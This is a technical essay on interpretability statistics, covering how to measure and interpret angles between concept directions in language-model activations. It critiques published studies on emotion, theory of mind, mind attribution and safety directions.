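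$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.75 means that the offset accounts for three quarters of the squared length. If a researcher represented belief by the average activation over belief stories, and distress by the average over distress stories, the cosine would be even higher, because averaging shrinks the parts specific to each story and leaves the offset. For the same reason, the cosine would also be high between belief and an unrelated topic such as the weather.

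Subtracting one average activation from another cancels any offset they share, so two directions computed this way can partly align even when the activations behind them are in different regions. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images is 53 times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the sad-to-happy direction in images has a cosine of 0.47 with the sad-to-happy direction in sentences, about 30 standard deviations above the $1/\sqrt d$ level.

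Two directions can be almost at right angles and still control the same property. Zeng and colleagues also found that UniAR's text and image directions for depth (whether things are near or far) had a cosine of only 0.03. Yet when they steered with these directions, the text direction had 85% of the image direction's effect on images, and the image direction had 96% of the text direction's effect on text. A small shared component may have been enough to produce these effects, because each vector was allowed its own range of strengths, and vectors needed larger strengths when transferred between text and images.

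An offset remains after the subtraction if only one of the two sets of texts has it, for example when a researcher uses weather reports as the comparison for both the belief texts and the distress texts. The directions for two unrelated concepts can then have a cosine of about 0.5, as with the shared format component in the previous section.

Random directions cannot reveal this problem, since they don't contain the shared component. The researcher needs a baseline of directions fitted in the same way, on the same kind of text, for concepts unrelated to the question, such as whether a character wears a hat or whether the story takes place in the morning. If the hat direction also has a cosine of 0.5 with the belief direction, a cosine of 0.5 between belief and distress doesn't indicate a special relationship.

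### Noise makes directions look further apart

An estimated direction is a true direction plus an error, $\hat d = d + e$. In thousands of dimensions, an error that is tiny in each unit can add up to more than the signal. Define the reliability of the estimate as

$$r=\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

This is also the cosine to expect between two independent estimates of the same direction. For two different concepts with independent errors, the error terms drop out of the dot product on average but still lengthen both vectors, so

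$$\cos_{\text{observed}}\approx\cos_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{r_1r_2}$$

If the true cosine is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, the observed cosine is about $0.9\times\sqrt{0.2}=0.40$. Two concepts that the model represents in nearly the same way would look loosely related. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula to correct for sampling noise in correlations between models.

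To estimate reliability, a researcher splits the texts into two halves, fits the direction on each and takes the cosine. Each half has only half the texts, so its squared error is twice as large. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the split-half cosine $r_{1/2}$ to the reliability of the full estimate:

$$r=\frac{2r_{1/2}}{1+r_{1/2}}$$

Reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 correspond to split-half cosines of 0.25 and 0.33. Correcting with the split-half cosines instead of the reliabilities can give an impossible value above 1. For example, dividing a measured cosine of 0.40 by $\sqrt{0.25\times0.33}$ gives a "true" cosine of about 1.4.

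Related texts have to stay in the same half. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fits sentiment directions from pleased and annoyed messages about the same topic. It assigns each topic to only one half, because a topic present in both would inflate the agreement. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits by patient. It compares a direction for the cost of missed cases with one for the cost of false alarms, and judges their cosine against the split-half values instead of against 1.

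The correction sometimes changes little. Zeng and colleagues' directions mostly had split-half cosines of at least 0.91, but the emotion and left-right directions from images were less stable in two models, with values from 0.45 to 0.84. In one of these models, Liquid, the text and image directions for emotion had a cosine of 0.02. Even with the lowest reliability in that range, the corrected cosine is only about 0.03, so noise does not explain the lack of strong alignment.

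The correction has two limits. First, reliability measures only random error, so a difference in format that affects every text will appear in both halves and make a direction look very reliable. Second, the correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. If the belief and distress directions use the same neutral texts, they share the error in the neutral average, and two directions made entirely of noise will have a cosine of about 0.5. The crossed design in the previous section avoids this because its four groups of stories enter the two directions with different combinations of signs, so the shared errors cancel on average if the groups are equally large and equally variable.

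### Accurate probes with unstable directions

A probe can be accurate even when its direction is unreliable. Suppose each of 4,096 units has a variance of 1 within each class, the units are uncorrelated, and the true difference in means has length 4. With 100 texts per class, the error in the estimated difference has a squared length of about $4096\times(1/100+1/100)\approx82$, compared with 16 for the true difference. The reliability is $16/98\approx0.16$. Yet a probe that uses the estimated difference as its direction has an AUROC of about 0.87 on new texts, because its errors are spread over thousands of units and mostly average out in the score. Two probes fitted to separate samples of this size would both classify well, but the cosine between their directions would be about 0.16.

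Rodrigues and Kang found this kind of instability in their puzzle-solving model. They gave it mazes on a 30 by 30 grid and trained linear probes for properties of single cells, repeating the training with five random seeds. At the last step of the model's slower-updating state, the results were:

| What the probe predicts about a cell | Accuracy (%) | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| It is a wall | 100.0 | 0.79 |
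| It is on the shortest path | 98.6 | 0.77 |
| It is free | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| It is passable but off the path | 98.5 | 0.47 |
| It is a corner on the path | 81.0 | 0.19 |
| It is a junction | 77.8 | 0.07 |
| It is near the goal | 84.9 | 0.06 |
| It is near the start | 83.0 | 0.06 |
| It is a dead end | 83.5 | 0.02 |

Two estimates of the dead-end direction agree no better than two random directions do, so we couldn't conclude from a cosine of 0 between the dead-end and junction directions whether the model separates the two. The probes may also be worse than their accuracies suggest, because in a maze where four in five cells are not dead ends, a probe that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

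The correction can fail when errors are not independent, as Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku results show. They trained probes for whether a cell's digit is repeated in its row, column or box. With the same seed, the directions for these three violations had an average cosine of about 0.95. Across seeds, two directions for the same violation had a cosine of only 0.71. If the errors were independent, directions for different violations could not be more similar than directions for the same violation. The correction would give 1.34, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The three probes probably made the same errors because they learned from the same cells. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the probes read a shared direction for broken rules. They may well be right, but the shared errors also contribute to the 0.95.

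### Weighting by the data

The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, although a probe's scores depend only on those in which the activations vary. The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores over a set of texts, because the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the terms under the square roots are their variances. It would equal the ordinary cosine if all units had the same variance and were uncorrelated with each other.

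The measured angle depends on which texts we use to compute the covariance $\Sigma$. To measure how a belief probe behaves on distress stories, we compute $\Sigma$ from the distress stories. The result can differ from that for a distress probe on belief stories, which uses the covariance of the belief stories.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved that this measure is closely tied to the AUROC of one concept's probe on another concept's texts. Let $u$ be the belief probe. Suppose that half of the distress stories are positive, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance within them. The belief probe separates the two classes by

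$$s=\frac{u\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_Wu}}$$

standard deviations. Now draw one upset story and one calm story at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of $u\cdot\delta$ and a variance of $2u^\top\Sigma_Wu$. If the scores are Gaussian, the probability that the upset story scores higher is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

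The next step compares $u$ with the best linear probe for distress, Fisher's direction $v=\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, which separates the classes by $z=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta}$ standard deviations. The total covariance of the distress stories includes the gap between the classes as well as the scatter within them, so $\Sigma=\Sigma_W+\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. Multiplying out gives

$$u^\top\Sigma v=(u\cdot\delta)\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right),\qquad u^\top\Sigma u=u^\top\Sigma_Wu\left(1+\tfrac{s^2}{4}\right),\qquad v^\top\Sigma v=z^2\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right)$$

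and dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac sz\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}\quad\text{for large }z$$

Both the AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are S-shaped functions of $s$. Plotted against each other, their curves nearly cancel and leave an almost straight line through an AUROC of 0.5 with a slope of about 0.56. Writing $m$ for the Mahalanobis cosine and solving for the AUROC at large $z$ gives $\Phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,m/\sqrt{1-m^2}\right)$:

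| Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC on the other concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

Negative values mirror these, so -0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.21.

Ying and colleagues tested the relationship at four layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks such as classifying sentiment or topic. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition. For the ordinary cosine, $R^2$ ranged from 0.72 on the gender datasets to 0.06 on the standard language tasks, where it was almost useless for predicting transfer. Correcting each unit for its own variance but ignoring the correlations between units did not help, and gave an $R^2$ of 0.002 on the language tasks.

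### Where the law fails

The straight line depends on four conditions. The covariance has to be the total one, $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma_W$ is used instead, the Mahalanobis cosine becomes exactly $s/z$ and the two curves no longer cancel. On the truthfulness data, this lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.83. The reference direction has to be close to Fisher's, and with a difference in means $R^2$ was 0.79. The classes also have to be well separated and about equally common. In simulations with separations between 0.1 and 2, each target had its own slope, and a single line had an $R^2$ of 0.67. With positives as rare as 0.4%, an imbalance that monitors for rare behaviour have to handle, the slope became steeper and $R^2$ was 0.84.

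The correlated two-unit example from the previous section makes two of these failures concrete. There the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8, and the Fisher probe for belief is (1, -0.8). On distress, which raises only the second unit, the probe has $s=-0.8/0.6\approx-1.33$, so its AUROC is about 0.17. With the total covariance of the distress stories, its Mahalanobis cosine with the Fisher probe for distress is

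$$-0.8\times\sqrt{\frac{1+2.78/4}{1+1.78/4}}\approx-0.87$$

The large-$z$ formula would convert -0.87 into an AUROC below 0.01, which is far too extreme because the best probe for distress separates the classes by only $z\approx1.67$ standard deviations. The exact formula, which includes $z$, gives 0.17.

The difference-in-means direction for belief, (1, 0), has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on distress, and its Mahalanobis cosine with the Fisher probe is 0, as it should be. But its Mahalanobis cosine with the difference-in-means direction for distress, (0, 1), is $0.8/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.72$, even though neither direction separates the other concept better than chance. The cosine is high because the noise in the two scores is correlated. A high Mahalanobis cosine between two difference-in-means directions, which many studies of empathy and sycophancy use, therefore would not show that one can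 substitute for the other.

### The same evidence twice

A paper might report that a belief probe has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.5 with a distress probe and an AUROC of 0.79 on distress. These numbers are a single finding, because for a given set of distress stories with Gaussian scores, both are functions of $s$ and either can be calculated from the other.

The connection is even closer when $z$ is large. The reference probe then scores all upset stories nearly alike and all calm stories nearly alike, so its score is effectively the label. The Mahalanobis cosine becomes the correlation between the belief probe's score and the distress label, and $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is the standard formula for this correlation when the classes are equally common. AUROC measures the same association using the ranks of the scores.

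Ying and colleagues' data seem close to this case. Their estimates of $z$ exceed 20 for every dataset and reach 2,725, while an AUROC of 0.95 on new texts requires a separation of only about 2.3. Most of their datasets had fewer training texts than the activations have dimensions, so a linear probe could reproduce the training labels almost exactly, which probably inflated the estimates.

The measure also needs labelled texts for the target concept, and a researcher who has those can compute the AUROC directly. It cannot serve as independent, geometric support for a result about transfer. It is still useful for explaining why the ordinary cosine predicts transfer so badly, and it is a better way to compare two probes intended for particular data.

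### The causal inner product

Weighting by the data is one answer to the question of which dimensions should count. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another in 2023, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model's last step compares its final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector, and gives the token a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma_y)$. Now choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace every $\gamma_y$ by $A\gamma_y$ and replace $\lambda$ by $(A^{-1})^\top\lambda$. Every dot product stays the same, and so does every probability. But the angles between token vectors can change. With

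$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and an angle of 90 degrees becomes 45. The model's outputs therefore do not determine the ordinary angle between two such directions.

Park and colleagues look for an inner product in which an angle of 90 degrees has a meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can change without the other, as a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. Such concepts should be at right angles. With some further assumptions, this leads to the causal inner product

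$$\langle a,b\rangle=a^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}b$$

for directions among the token vectors, where $\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of those vectors over the vocabulary. If we apply $A$ to everything, the covariance changes in just the way needed to keep this product constant. For directions among the final activations, the matching product uses $\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)$ itself, which gives it the same form as the Mahalanobis cosine. As Ying and colleagues point out, the difference is that Park and colleagues have one matrix for the whole model, computed from its vocabulary, whereas theirs comes from the activations on a particular task.

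The causal inner product is of limited help in comparing the directions for Tom's belief and Tom's distress. It applies most naturally to the last layer and to concepts that can be expressed by swapping one word for another, and no such swap turns a true belief about the keys into a false one. Using it to test whether concepts are separable is also somewhat circular, because its definition assumes that separable concepts are perpendicular.

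### When a concept needs more than one direction

All of these measures compare one direction with another, but a model may use several directions for a concept. In the crossed design, for example, the difference for a false belief might point one way when Tom is upset and another way when he is cheerful, so the two differences span a plane. Similarly, separating six emotions linearly can take up to five dimensions.

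Principal angles extend the comparison to such subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$.

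Suppose the belief plane contains the first and second axes and the distress plane contains the first and third. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the planes share exactly one line. A researcher who happened to fit the second axis for belief and the third for distress would get a cosine of 0 and miss the overlap.

Subspaces can look more aligned by chance than single directions do, because the method searches for the best match. For random subspaces of $p$ and $q$ dimensions, both small compared with $d$, the largest cosine is around $(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)/\sqrt d$. With two 10-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.1, roughly six times the standard deviation for single directions, and with 50 dimensions each it is about 0.22. Fitting more directions also adds noise. Split-half estimates and shuffled labels work for subspaces too. Principal angles can also account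 for correlations in the data if they are computed in the geometry given by $\Sigma$, which statisticians call canonical correlation analysis.

### Nonsense categories

A tidy geometric pattern may stop looking meaningful once the same method is applied to meaningless categories. Park and colleagues used their inner product in a second study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They reported that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to mammal, is perpendicular to the direction of the general concept. They also found that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of corners.

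A 2024 post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reran the published code with two new sets of words. The first had six groups of emotion words, including joy and sadness. The second had five "categories" of around a hundred random words each, one of which included toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, contrary to the post's prediction that they would point in opposite directions. The random categories showed the same right angles as the animals and also formed a simplex.

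The result for joy and sadness is less damaging than the post suggests. If the joy direction is a component for emotion in general plus one for pleasantness, and the sadness direction is the same emotion component minus the pleasantness one, the two directions are exactly perpendicular when the components are equally long. That explanation does not apply to the random lists. Rescaling by the covariance of the vocabulary gives every dimension the same variance, so unrelated averages should be close to perpendicular by chance. Any set of points also forms a simplex unless three of them lie on a line, four on a plane, and so on. The post relies on plots rather than a formal test, but the argument from dimension does not depend on them. The animals may still have a real hierarchy in the model, but the right angles and the simplex are not evidence for it, because they would appear without one.

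Subtracting the mean from a set of directions can also make them look opposed when they are not. If $k$ directions are equally long and mutually perpendicular, subtracting their mean from each gives every pair a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$. For three directions this is -0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore uses a baseline near 120 degrees instead of 90 for three vectors of similar length that add up to about zero. With six emotions, the expected cosine is -0.2, which someone might mistake for mild opposition between joy and sadness.

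### Reading modules off a clustered matrix

Researchers comparing many concepts often arrange the cosines in a matrix and look for blocks of high values. Empathy, comfort and distress might form one block, and beliefs, knowledge and intentions another. This pattern alone doesn't show that the model has one module for feelings and another for thoughts.

Such blocks can come from the data instead. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) fitted directions for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs in image classifiers, using a method designed to be less sensitive to noise than ordinary classifier weights. The matrix of cosines had clear blocks that resembled those in a matrix of how often the labels occur together. Beard and necktie had similar directions because both are common in pictures of men, so the similarity does not show that the classifier has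 a module for beards and neckties. Texts about people have the same problem, since stories about comfort usually contain distress and stories about deception usually contain false beliefs.

Erogullari and colleagues then refit the directions with a penalty for any pair that was not perpendicular. The directions became almost perpendicular, while their AUROC stayed nearly the same. The classifiers themselves had not changed, so neither the earlier blocks nor their later absence was the only possible description of them. When a concept can be read about equally well along many directions, the angle depends partly on which of them the researcher's method selects.

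Before interpreting blocks in a matrix of social concepts, a researcher should therefore build two more matrices for comparison. One uses meaningless categories, with the same number of texts, the same formula and the same centring, and the other records how often the labels occur together. A clustering algorithm will find groups in all three. Blocks that also appear in the matrix of meaningless categories come from the method, and blocks that match the label matrix may come from the texts. Any remaining blocks show only that some directions are closer together than others. Showing that the model computes the concepts in separate places would still require interventions.

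## Angles measured between social-cognitive directions

If safety training suppresses a model's claims of consciousness without affecting its theory of mind, it should change the angle between the model's safety and mind-attribution directions but not the angle between its safety and theory-of-mind directions. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing the pretrained Llama-3-8B with its instruction-tuned version, which also had safety training.

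They fitted three directions at every layer of both models, each as a difference in means at the last token. The safety direction runs from complying with a harmful request to refusing it. The mind-attribution direction runs from denying to affirming that something, such as a robot or the ocean, has a mental attribute. The theory-of-mind direction runs from incorrect to correct answers about what a character in a story thinks or wants. At layer 32, the last, the angles with the safety direction were:

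| Direction | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | 97° (cosine -0.12) | 122° (cosine -0.53) |
| Theory of mind | 85° (cosine 0.09) | 77° (cosine 0.22) |

Averaged over all 32 layers, the cosine between the safety and mind attribution directions fell by 0.167 (p < 0.001), while the cosine between safety and theory of mind changed by +0.001 (p = 0.956). Kim and colleagues conclude that the tuned model represents mind attribution as unsafe, while theory of mind and safety remain "virtually unrelated".

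They also ran a placebo test to check whether the shift came simply from talking about robots and animals. For the same subjects, they fitted a direction for physical or functional properties, such as whether the average robot is durable. Its cosine with safety changed by only +0.036 (p = 0.228), so the subjects alone do not explain the shift. But many people would reject the claim that a robot is conscious, while the claim that it is durable is uncontroversial, so the tuned model might oppose doubtful claims in general. False physical claims about the same subjects, such as that the average robot digests food, would be a better control.

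A second control, with different subjects and no mental attributes, shifted by +0.117 (p = 0.007). So a direction unrelated to minds can move noticeably during instruction tuning, and it isn't clear that an unaffected concept should show no change.

### The missing angle

The text of the study gives no angle between mind attribution and theory of mind themselves, although computing it would take only one more dot product per layer. Their angles with safety say little about it. If two directions make angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with a third, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

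$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)\le\cos\theta\le\cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

This allows the angle between mind attribution and theory of mind to be anywhere from 12 to 178 degrees in the pretrained model and from 45 to 161 degrees in the tuned model. The two directions could therefore have been nearly the same before tuning, and they could still overlap substantially afterwards.

The p-value of 0.956 is not evidence that the cosine between safety and theory of mind stayed the same. The 95% interval for the average change, about -0.02 to +0.02, is more informative, but it is too narrow. It treats the 32 layers as independent observations, although neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. The average can also hide changes that cancel. At layer 32 the cosine rose by 0.14, which is nearly as large as the average shift for mind attribution.

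All of these angles come from one pair of models. Instruction tuning changes many things besides safety, so even a reliable shift would not show that safety training caused it.

The behavioural results cover three models and broadly agree with the angles. Removing a refusal direction raised the models' attribution of mind to technology by 2.13 points on the 0 to 10 scale, their attribution of mind to natural things such as mountains and the ocean by 2.32, and their ratings of their own consciousness by 2.10. The increase for humans was only 0.74 (p = 0.050). The theory-of-mind scores that Kim and colleagues pooled over the models did not change significantly, but in Llama-3-8B, the only model with measured angles, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, by 8.6, 0.5 and 2.8 points. The first benchmark has only 70 questions, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain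 of about 4, so a serious loss of theory of mind in this model remains possible.

In addition, they derived the direction they removed from harmful and harmless requests, while the one in the table came from refusals and compliant answers. Without a comparison of the two directions, the angles can't explain the change in behaviour.

### A thousand concepts for comparison

We need to know the usual angle between two concepts to judge whether 77 degrees means "virtually unrelated". In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) fitted 1,036 directions in the same way, giving a large set for comparison.

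Scherbakov and colleagues defined each direction by a concept and its opposite, such as warmth and coldness, with a short description of the contrast. Two language models then wrote pairs of stories from shared setups, one story for each side, in five languages and ten genres. That gave 1,000 stories per side and about two million in all. Each direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sides, leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story. The team computed the directions in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B.

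In Qwen3-8B at layer 22, the direction for warmth has these cosines with other directions:

| Compared with warmth versus coldness | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy versus indifference | 0.943 | 19° |
| Emotional availability versus withdrawal | 0.887 | 28° |
| Care versus harm | 0.850 | 32° |
| Median of all 1,035 other concepts | 0.163 | 81° |

The median is about ten times the standard deviation for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. It also understates how much the concepts overlap, because positive and negative cosines partly balance. The size of a typical cosine follows from another result in the study. Scherbakov and colleagues stacked the 1,036 vectors, each scaled to length 1, into a matrix and found 10.3 "effective modes" at layer 25. They calculated this number from the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, and for $N$ vectors of length 1 it equals

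$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}=\frac{N^2}{\sum_{j,k}\cos^2(v_j,v_k)}$$

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the average squared cosine, so the average squared cosine is 1/10.3, or about 0.097, and its square root is 0.31. The cosine of 0.22 between safety and theory of mind in Llama-3-8B is well above the level for random directions. By this standard, though, it is ordinary for two concepts and isn't a sign of a special relationship, although the models and texts differ.

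Much of the overlap comes from a few components that many concepts share. The largest, which Scherbakov and colleagues interpret as valence (good versus bad), accounts for 23% to 25% of the vectors' total squared length in the three models. Warmth, honesty and fairness all range from bad to good, so their directions will partly align even if the model handles them quite differently.

### What "distinguishable" means

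The warmth and empathy directions have a cosine of 0.943, so they might be two noisy estimates of the same direction. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this possibility for every concept. They split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 per side, fitted a direction on each half, and corrected the agreement between the halves to estimate the noise in the full direction. The median cosine between halves was 0.994 to 0.995, so the noise was small. They then measured the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour, taking the two directions from different halves so that shared noise could not make them look closer. In all three models, this distance was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise for every concept, with both measured by the sine of the angle.

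Sampling noise can't account for the 19-degree angle between the warmth and empathy directions, so the two are distinguishable. But with enough stories, a small, consistent difference in topic or style would make almost any two directions distinguishable.

The direction fitted for a concept also depends consistently on which language model wrote the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues used stories from two language models and fitted each concept separately on each writer's stories. The median cosine between the two directions was about 0.87 in all three probed models, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. Noise explains very little of this angle, because each direction was fitted on 500 stories per side, as in the split-half test. Changing the writer typically turned a concept's direction by more than the angle between the directions for warmth and empathy.

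Particular words seem to matter less. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten concepts with neutral nouns and refitted the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. A handful of words is therefore unlikely to produce most of the directions, but broader differences between the stories still could.

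Even if a difference between two directions comes from the concepts themselves, it does not show how the model computes them. The model could produce the same two directions whether it computes warmth and empathy together or separately. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high score on one direction may come from a nearby or correlated one, and that individual scores do not identify mechanisms.

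Each concept's nearest neighbours are nearly the same in all three models. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked its cosines with all the others and compared the rankings between models. The median correlation was 0.987. The models may organise these concepts similarly, but we would also expect this result if the cosines mostly reflect the stories, since all three models were given the same ones.

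The stories are public and include groups on theory of mind and on the moral status of AI. Anyone could use them to fit directions close to those of Kim and colleagues and calculate the missing angle. They could also compare the angle in gemma-2-9b before and after instruction tuning, which Kim and colleagues did not do because they had no access to the pretrained Gemma models.

### Emotions in the message and in the reply

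For empathy, it matters whose emotion a direction represents. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied how users' emotions carry over into the replies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *From Encoding to Generation*. They treat representing the user's emotion as the model's counterpart of cognitive empathy, and producing a suitable response as its counterpart of affective empathy.

Bollepally and colleagues took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, most of them written in the first person, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger. The average activations for the ten emotions had pairwise cosines above 0.99 because all such texts share a large offset, so they subtracted the overall average from each emotion's average. They also trained a probe to choose among the ten emotions. At layer 11 it was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and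 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words.

The angles between the probe's directions are a poor guide to how well the model separates the emotions:

| Pair | Cosine between probe directions | Accuracy of a probe for this pair | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 0.446 | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry and furious | 0.411 | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Sad and devastated | 0.213 | 75.5% | 66.7% |

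Guessing would give 50% for each pair. The directions for "afraid" and "terrified" are 64 degrees apart, yet a probe can barely distinguish the two emotions and does no better than the word-based classifier. Such wide angles are partly a result of the method. A probe that chooses among ten emotions needs weights that favour each one over the other nine, so fitting it pushes the weights for similar emotions apart. In a standard probe of this type, with a penalty on squared weights, the ten weight vectors also add up to zero, so the average cosine between pairs is about -0.11 if the vectors are equally long. The cosine of 0.079 between "anxious" and "afraid" is then above average for the set.

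Bollepally and colleagues had the model reply to 200 new messages as a medical assistant. They measured the cosine between each text's average activation at layer 11 and the direction for the user's emotion. The cosine fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies, and was lower for the reply in 77% of cases. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), but rose by 0.070 for "grateful". They conclude that representing an emotion and generating an emotionally responsive reply are separable processes.

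The fall in the cosine does not establish that the model represents the user's emotion and the reply's emotion separately. The cosine compares one direction across two kinds of text, and a good reply to an angry user is usually calm. A model with a single mechanism for both emotions could therefore produce the same fall by answering anger calmly. Bollepally and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest that a supportive reply may transform the speaker's emotion. A test of separate representations would need one direction for what the user feels and another for what the reply expresses, fitted at the same tokens. The texts would need to include calm replies to angry users and angry replies to calm users.

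Another problem is that the results for positive emotions may reflect an upbeat tone that the model uses with everyone. The direction for "grateful" was the best match for 85% of the replies to grateful users, and the direction for "hopeful" was the best match for 75% of the replies to hopeful users. The model may have carried these emotions over from the users, but if its usual tone explains the matches, replies to frightened users would often match "hopeful" too. The paper also reports that alignment declines towards the end of a reply, but its appendix has an unfilled placeholder where the supporting values should be.

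Anthropic's study of emotion directions, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), also used stories written by a language model. As Scherbakov and colleagues describe the method, each emotion's direction is its average activation minus the average over all the other emotions. They argue that if most of the others are unpleasant, a direction for calm computed this way mainly represents pleasant versus unpleasant feelings, and that adding or removing an emotion changes the direction's meaning. The angles between such directions therefore also depend on which emotions are in the set. This is why Scherbakov and colleagues contrast each concept with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious.

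One experiment from the Anthropic study bears more directly on whose emotion a direction represents. A user says they feel really great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, and only the dose changes between prompts. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated this with their own directions in three open models and added ibuprofen and cough syrup. In each model, the two most responsive directions rose with the dose but barely moved when the user instead reported a number of steps walked. The Tylenol user claims to feel great at every dose, so these directions can't be tracking only the user's stated mood. They might represent the danger, or the concern the reply is about to express. However, Scherbakov and colleagues picked them from 1,036 candidates because they rose with the doses and not with the steps, so some such pattern was bound to appear. Choosing the directions in advance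 would make the test fairer.

### Human partners, AI partners and concepts of mind

A model might also represent whether it is talking to a person or a machine, and that distinction could overlap with its concepts of mind. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* examined this in LLaMA-2-13B-Chat with 2,000 simulated conversations. The instructions described the model's partner as either a human, such as Gregory, or an AI, such as ChatGPT, but the partner was actually another copy of the same model. When the partner was described as human, the model asked more questions and used more filler words and mental-state phrases.

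Metzgar fitted logistic probes for the label at the point where the model is about to reply. The best probe was 79.5% accurate, and the average over layers was 73.6%. In a control, the instructions gave "a human" or "an AI" as a meaningless code word, and the average accuracy was 51.7%. So the words alone don't explain the result. But only the main experiment used names like Gregory and ChatGPT and had conversations that differed in style, so the probes may have picked up the names or the style instead of a representation of the partner.

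To find out what else the partner direction contains, Metzgar built a direction for each of ten mental topics, including emotions, attention and social cognition, using 40 prompts about a human and 40 about an AI per topic. For attention, one prompt describes a human searching a cluttered desk, and its counterpart describes an AI scanning a database. Metzgar also built two control directions, one contrasting biological processes in humans with their AI equivalents and the other contrasting round shapes with angular ones.

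All ten mental directions were significantly more aligned with the partner probe than either control (shapes or biology) was (p < 0.001). Results were mixed for three aspects of conversation. Formality and helpfulness did not differ significantly from shapes, and expertise did not differ significantly from biology. Metzgar concludes that the partner direction contains information specific to mind.

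The comparison with biology matters most because every mental direction includes the difference between a human and an AI, and so would align with the partner probe to some extent whatever its topic. The biological direction also includes that difference, but it aligned less. However, biology is only one topic, and its prompts may be unusual in other ways. Testing more non-mental topics, such as clothing or travel, would make the conclusion more secure.

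Work on measuring how the ten mental directions align with each other is still in progress. Interpreting their cosines will require first removing the difference between humans and AIs that the directions share. This shared difference alone could give two unrelated topics a cosine of about 0.5, as could a format component shared by two datasets.

Metzgar also steered the model with the partner probe's weights. Pushing towards "human" instead of "AI" significantly changed 13 of 21 measures of style, with more questions, filler words and mental-state phrases. So the direction affects how the model writes, but this doesn't show whether the model uses its concepts of mind to do so. Many of the same changes could come from a casual register, which people also tend to use more with each other than with machines.

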